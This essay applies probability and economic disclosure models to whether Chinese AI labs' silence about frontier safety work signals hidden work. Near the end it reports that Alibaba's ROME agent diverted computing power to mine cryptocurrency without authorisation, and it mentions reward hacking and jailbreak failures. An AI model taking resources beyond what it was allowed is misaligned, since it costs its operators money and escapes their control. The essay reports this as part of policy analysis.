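Let p be the chance, before we look at what a company has published, that it does substantial frontier safety work. Let q be the chance that it would publish some of that work if it did any. If the company turns out to be silent, the chance that it does the work is

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)]

To illustrate the formula, suppose that 50 of 100 companies do safety work (p = 0.5) and that 40 of those 50 publish it (q = 0.8). Of the 60 silent companies, 10 do the work, so the chance that a silent company does it is about 0.17. If only 10 of the 50 publish (q = 0.2), 40 of the 90 silent companies do the work, and the chance rises to about 0.44.

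The table gives the result for other values. All the values of p and q are illustrative, since nobody has measured either for a Chinese company.

| Chance of the work before we see the silence (p) | After silence, if q = 0.2 | If q = 0.5 | If q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Good reasons for silence lower q, the chance that a company would publish its safety work, so silence becomes weaker evidence against hidden work. But they never raise the estimate above p, its value before we consider the silence. If a company would certainly keep everything private (q = 0), we learn nothing from its silence and the estimate stays at p. This is easy to forget after reading a long list of motives for secrecy, because each one makes hidden work easier to imagine. Confidence that the work exists has to come from other evidence,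 such as a leak, a survey answer or the size of a company's safety team.

The formula assumes that a company with no safety work publishes nothing. But such a company could publish a framework full of promises, or present a trivial test as a thorough one. Silence would be evidence of hidden safety work only if companies without safety work were more likely to publish than companies with it, which seems unlikely.

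### How likely is a company to publish?

Silence is stronger evidence against a large safety programme than against a single test, because a large programme has more results to publish. Suppose a programme would produce five kinds of results, for example on biology, cyber attacks, deception, manipulation and automated research, and that each has a 30 percent chance of publication. If the five decisions are independent, the chance that at least one result is published is about 83 percent. If we initially thought the programme was 50 percent likely to exist, complete silence would lower that to 14 percent. With the same starting estimate for a single test, silence would lower it only to 41 percent.

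Silence is therefore stronger evidence against the strong form of the invisible-work hypothesis than against the weak one. But a company's decisions about what to publish may not be independent. If a single executive has banned publishing anything about severe risks, five unpublished results are no more informative than one. Similarly, a series of releases without published safety work is strong evidence if the company decides afresh each time, but adds little if it follows a fixed policy.

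DeepSeek's earlier model R1 shows that early silence can be partly misleading. Before releasing the model, the company had done some of the safety work it later described in *Nature*, but it did most of the benchmark comparison after the release.

American companies also leave safety work unpublished, sometimes for reasons other than embarrassment or competition. *On closed-door AI safety research* mentions the worry that published research on misbehaving models could end up in the training data of later models and encourage them to misbehave. Researchers may also hold back an early finding because it could cause a false alarm. A realistic estimate of q, the probability that a company publishes the safety work it does, is therefore below 1 in both countries. The important question is how much lower it is in China.

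### Why silence looks like bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, in which a seller knows how good a product is, buyers don't, and the seller can either say something truthful or say nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a box of apples to explain why silence can fail to protect a seller with a bad product.

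Suppose a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and buyers know the seller has counted them. The seller can't lie but may leave the box unlabelled. If it held three apples, the seller could have written "at least three" and charged more, so buyers take a blank label to mean the box is empty. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Sellers expect buyers to reason this way, so they label their boxes with the actual count.

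Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but can't misreport them. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour, the buyer is extremely sceptical and assumes that anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything that matters.

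Economists call this process unravelling, because those with the best results disclose first and the next best then follow. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades, which lowers the average of the silent students to 2.45. The process continues until only the weakest student has nothing to gain.

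If this logic applied fully to AI companies, a company that said nothing about its safety work would have done none. Transformer's judgement of V3.2 comes close to that conclusion. But Grossman assumed that disclosure was free and that buyers knew the seller had the information, and later economists dropped each assumption.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises his model as one in which a manager releases information only if it is good enough to pass a threshold. The cost might be the expense of preparing and checking the information, or the advantage it gives to a rival. For a Chinese AI company, it could include the risk of a call from a regulator.

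A simple example shows how the downside of publishing changes what can be inferred from silence. Suppose the quality of companies' safety work is spread evenly from 0 (none) to 1 (excellent). The audience rewards each company according to the quality it believes the company has, and publishing lowers a company's payoff by c. A company of quality x gets x − c if it publishes and the average quality of all silent companies if it doesn't.

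Suppose companies with quality below some threshold T stay silent. Quality is evenly spread, so their average quality is T/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c. Companies with quality below 2c therefore stay silent, and their average quality is c.

| Cost of publishing (c) | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of silent companies |
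|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except at quality 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Those below 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | Those below 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | Those below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

When the cost of publishing, c, is 0.4, a company whose work is worth 0.7 gets 0.3 by publishing and 0.4 by staying silent. So a silent company may well have a good programme. But the average silent company is still worse than the average company, whose quality is 0.5. The two averages are equal only when c reaches 0.5 and nobody publishes. In this model, as in the probability calculation, costs make silence weaker evidence of a bad programme but don't make it evidence of a good one.

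The table also suggests why silence might mean different things in different countries. If the downside of publishing is 0.1 for an American company and 0.4 for a Chinese one (again, invented numbers), the average quality of work is 0.1 at a silent American company and 0.4 at a silent Chinese one. An observer who judged both by the American standard would underrate the Chinese company, but would be right to rank both below average.

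### When nobody knows whether there is a result

A company can have reasons to stay silent that don't involve rivals or regulators. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers also withhold information when disclosing it wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that the audience may not know whether the manager has any information. A manager with nothing to report usually can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, calls this the "benefit of doubt".

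Suppose a safety test on a model can give any result from 0, very alarming, to 1, very reassuring, with all values equally likely. Publishing is free, and half of all companies never ran the test. In Dye's model, companies that ran it publish results above about 0.41 and hide the rest. About 29 percent of silent companies are then hiding a result, and the rest never ran the test. In the earlier notation, p is 0.5 and q is about 0.59.

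If only one company in ten had skipped the test, the threshold would fall to about 0.24, because readers would be more suspicious of silence. About 68 percent of the silent companies would then be hiding a result. The same silence can suggest different things about companies with different reputations. OpenAI is widely known to run biological tests, so readers would suspect a bad result if it released a flagship model without the scores. Few people know whether DeepSeek runs such tests, so readers suspect that it has no result.

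In this model, all the results that companies hide are worse than those they publish. If DeepSeek had tested V3.2 and withheld the findings because they were worse, it would have done safety work that it kept private, but this would not be very reassuring.

Hidden results may come out after an outsider reports something alarming. According to *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988), managers who respond to bad news from elsewhere by revealing that things are less bad than feared show that they had withheld information. Suppose an American government laboratory reported that a Qwen model could help with a dangerous virology procedure, and Alibaba replied within a day with months-old test results showing that the help was minor. We would learn that Alibaba had done the test and kept the results private.

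### Where the theory fits Chinese companies badly

The models were built for sellers and investors, and several of their assumptions are doubtful for Chinese AI companies.

Disclosure theory usually assumes that what a company discloses is true, for instance because an auditor has checked it. Nobody audits most safety reports. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on open weights, but they can't easily confirm that a company's experts spent three weeks trying to get a model's help with a pathogen. If readers doubt a good report, the company gains less from publishing it, so even companies that do good safety work may not publish. This probably affects Chinese companies more, because some of their most attentive foreign readers already distrust them.

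The models also depend on everyone agreeing about what counts as good news. A high score on a cyber attack test can attract customers and alarm regulators. A low score may reassure regulators but embarrass a company that claims to match the best American AI models. We therefore can't infer from a company's silence whether an unpublished score was high or low.

Hashim thought DeepSeek's V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. If so, fear of publishing an alarming result is a poor explanation for the company's silence. DeepSeek might instead have preferred not to advertise a weakness, seen no benefit in publishing, or not run any tests.

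Companies can also choose whom to tell. *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* (Jorgensen, Li and Melumad, 2022) points out that disclosure research has neglected this choice, though a firm may share information privately with a few investors. A Chinese company could show a result to an official or a large customer and publish nothing. Outsiders could then infer little from its public silence about what it had told the people whose opinions mattered most to it.

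In the worked case, the audience rewards quality in full, but Chinese customers and investors seem to give little credit for frontier safety work. A weak reward has the same effect as a high cost. If the reward is half as strong, a company needs twice the quality advantage to justify the same cost, so a true cost of 0.2 works like a cost of 0.4. A company may therefore stay silent because the reward is weak, even if it fears no one.

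Smith mentions that Verrecchia's model is often criticized for assuming that the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on what the company has to disclose. For safety tests the cost surely varies, since publishing an alarming result hurts a company more than publishing a reassuring one. The results companies keep private would then be mostly alarming.

Managers in the models care only about how the audience values them right after the decision, but real managers sometimes publish bad news to build a reputation for honesty or avoid lawsuits. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that voluntary disclosure models could not explain how often managers forecast bad results. DeepSeek's publication of R1's jailbreak failures is a similar case, though *Nature*'s reviewers had some influence over it.

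Finally, Chinese companies are rarely completely silent. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A reader who applied this to a company that publishes coding scores and hallucination rates would be suspicious about everything it doesn't report. That suspicion is fair if the company has unpublished results, but the company may never have run the other tests.

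### Do the same incentives reduce the work?

In all these models, the quality of a company's work is fixed, and the company decides only whether to reveal it. A real company also decides how much work to do, and it may do less if it expects no credit for work it can't or won't publish. The conditions that lower q could then lower p as well.

If weak rewards for publishing also discourage the work itself, that could cancel out everything the hypothesis gains from reasons for secrecy. Take an American company with a 0.5 chance of doing safety work (p) and a 0.8 chance of publishing it if it does (q). If the company is silent, the chance that it does the work is 0.17. Now suppose that weaker rewards in China reduce q to 0.2. If p stayed at 0.5, the chance after silence would rise to 0.44. If p also fell to 0.2, the chance would be 0.17 again, and if p fell only to 0.4, it would be about 0.35.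 So the hypothesis depends heavily on how much of the work companies would still do without public credit.

Some reasons for silence probably discourage safety testing itself more than others do. Weak rewards discourage both testing and publication. Fear of exposing censorship should mainly affect publication, because a company can run an honesty test internally without showing outsiders how its model handles Chinese history. Fear of trouble with officials falls somewhere between. A company can hide an alarming result, but a manager who doesn't want to publish it may not want it on file either. If an official asks what the company knew, the safest answer is that it knew nothing, and not testing is the easiest way to make that answer true.

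*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that if a law made companies publish safety research, some might relabel it as capability work or invest less in it. A company that dislikes the consequences of publishing can avoid them by not doing the work, and a law would make this more tempting. But the essay also argues that secrecy could increase the total amount of safety work, although some of it would be duplication, because competitors that can't copy a company's methods may have to build their own safety teams.

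### What can sustain work that earns no credit

A company may do safety work because regulators demand it, the product needs it, or its staff believe in it, even if it never intends to publish the work.

Regulation clearly makes Chinese AI companies more likely to do content security work, most of which the public never sees. This suggests that companies also do work they can't advertise. But the same rules don't require frontier risk evaluations, so they do little to make frontier safety work more likely.

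A company that sells agents has a commercial reason to look for some loss-of-control problems, whether or not it ever writes about them. In a discussion under the essay, its author gave the example of an agent that diverts computing power to tasks nobody authorised. Alibaba's ROME agent did almost exactly this when it began mining cryptocurrency. Such behaviour might be an early sign of a much more dangerous system, but a business customer would want to prevent it anyway because it costs money. Companies have a similar reason to look for reward hacking and insecure code.

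This reason is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, which mostly threatens people other than the customer. One commenter admitted that, as a customer, they did not care at all about the likelihood of catastrophic risks from a vendor.

Biological tests, then, depend mostly on the conviction of staff and managers. Conviction may be enough for a small test, since a few determined researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba could run a public virology benchmark in their spare time. They would need management's support to hire biologists or delay a release, and outsiders know very little about how much support they would get.
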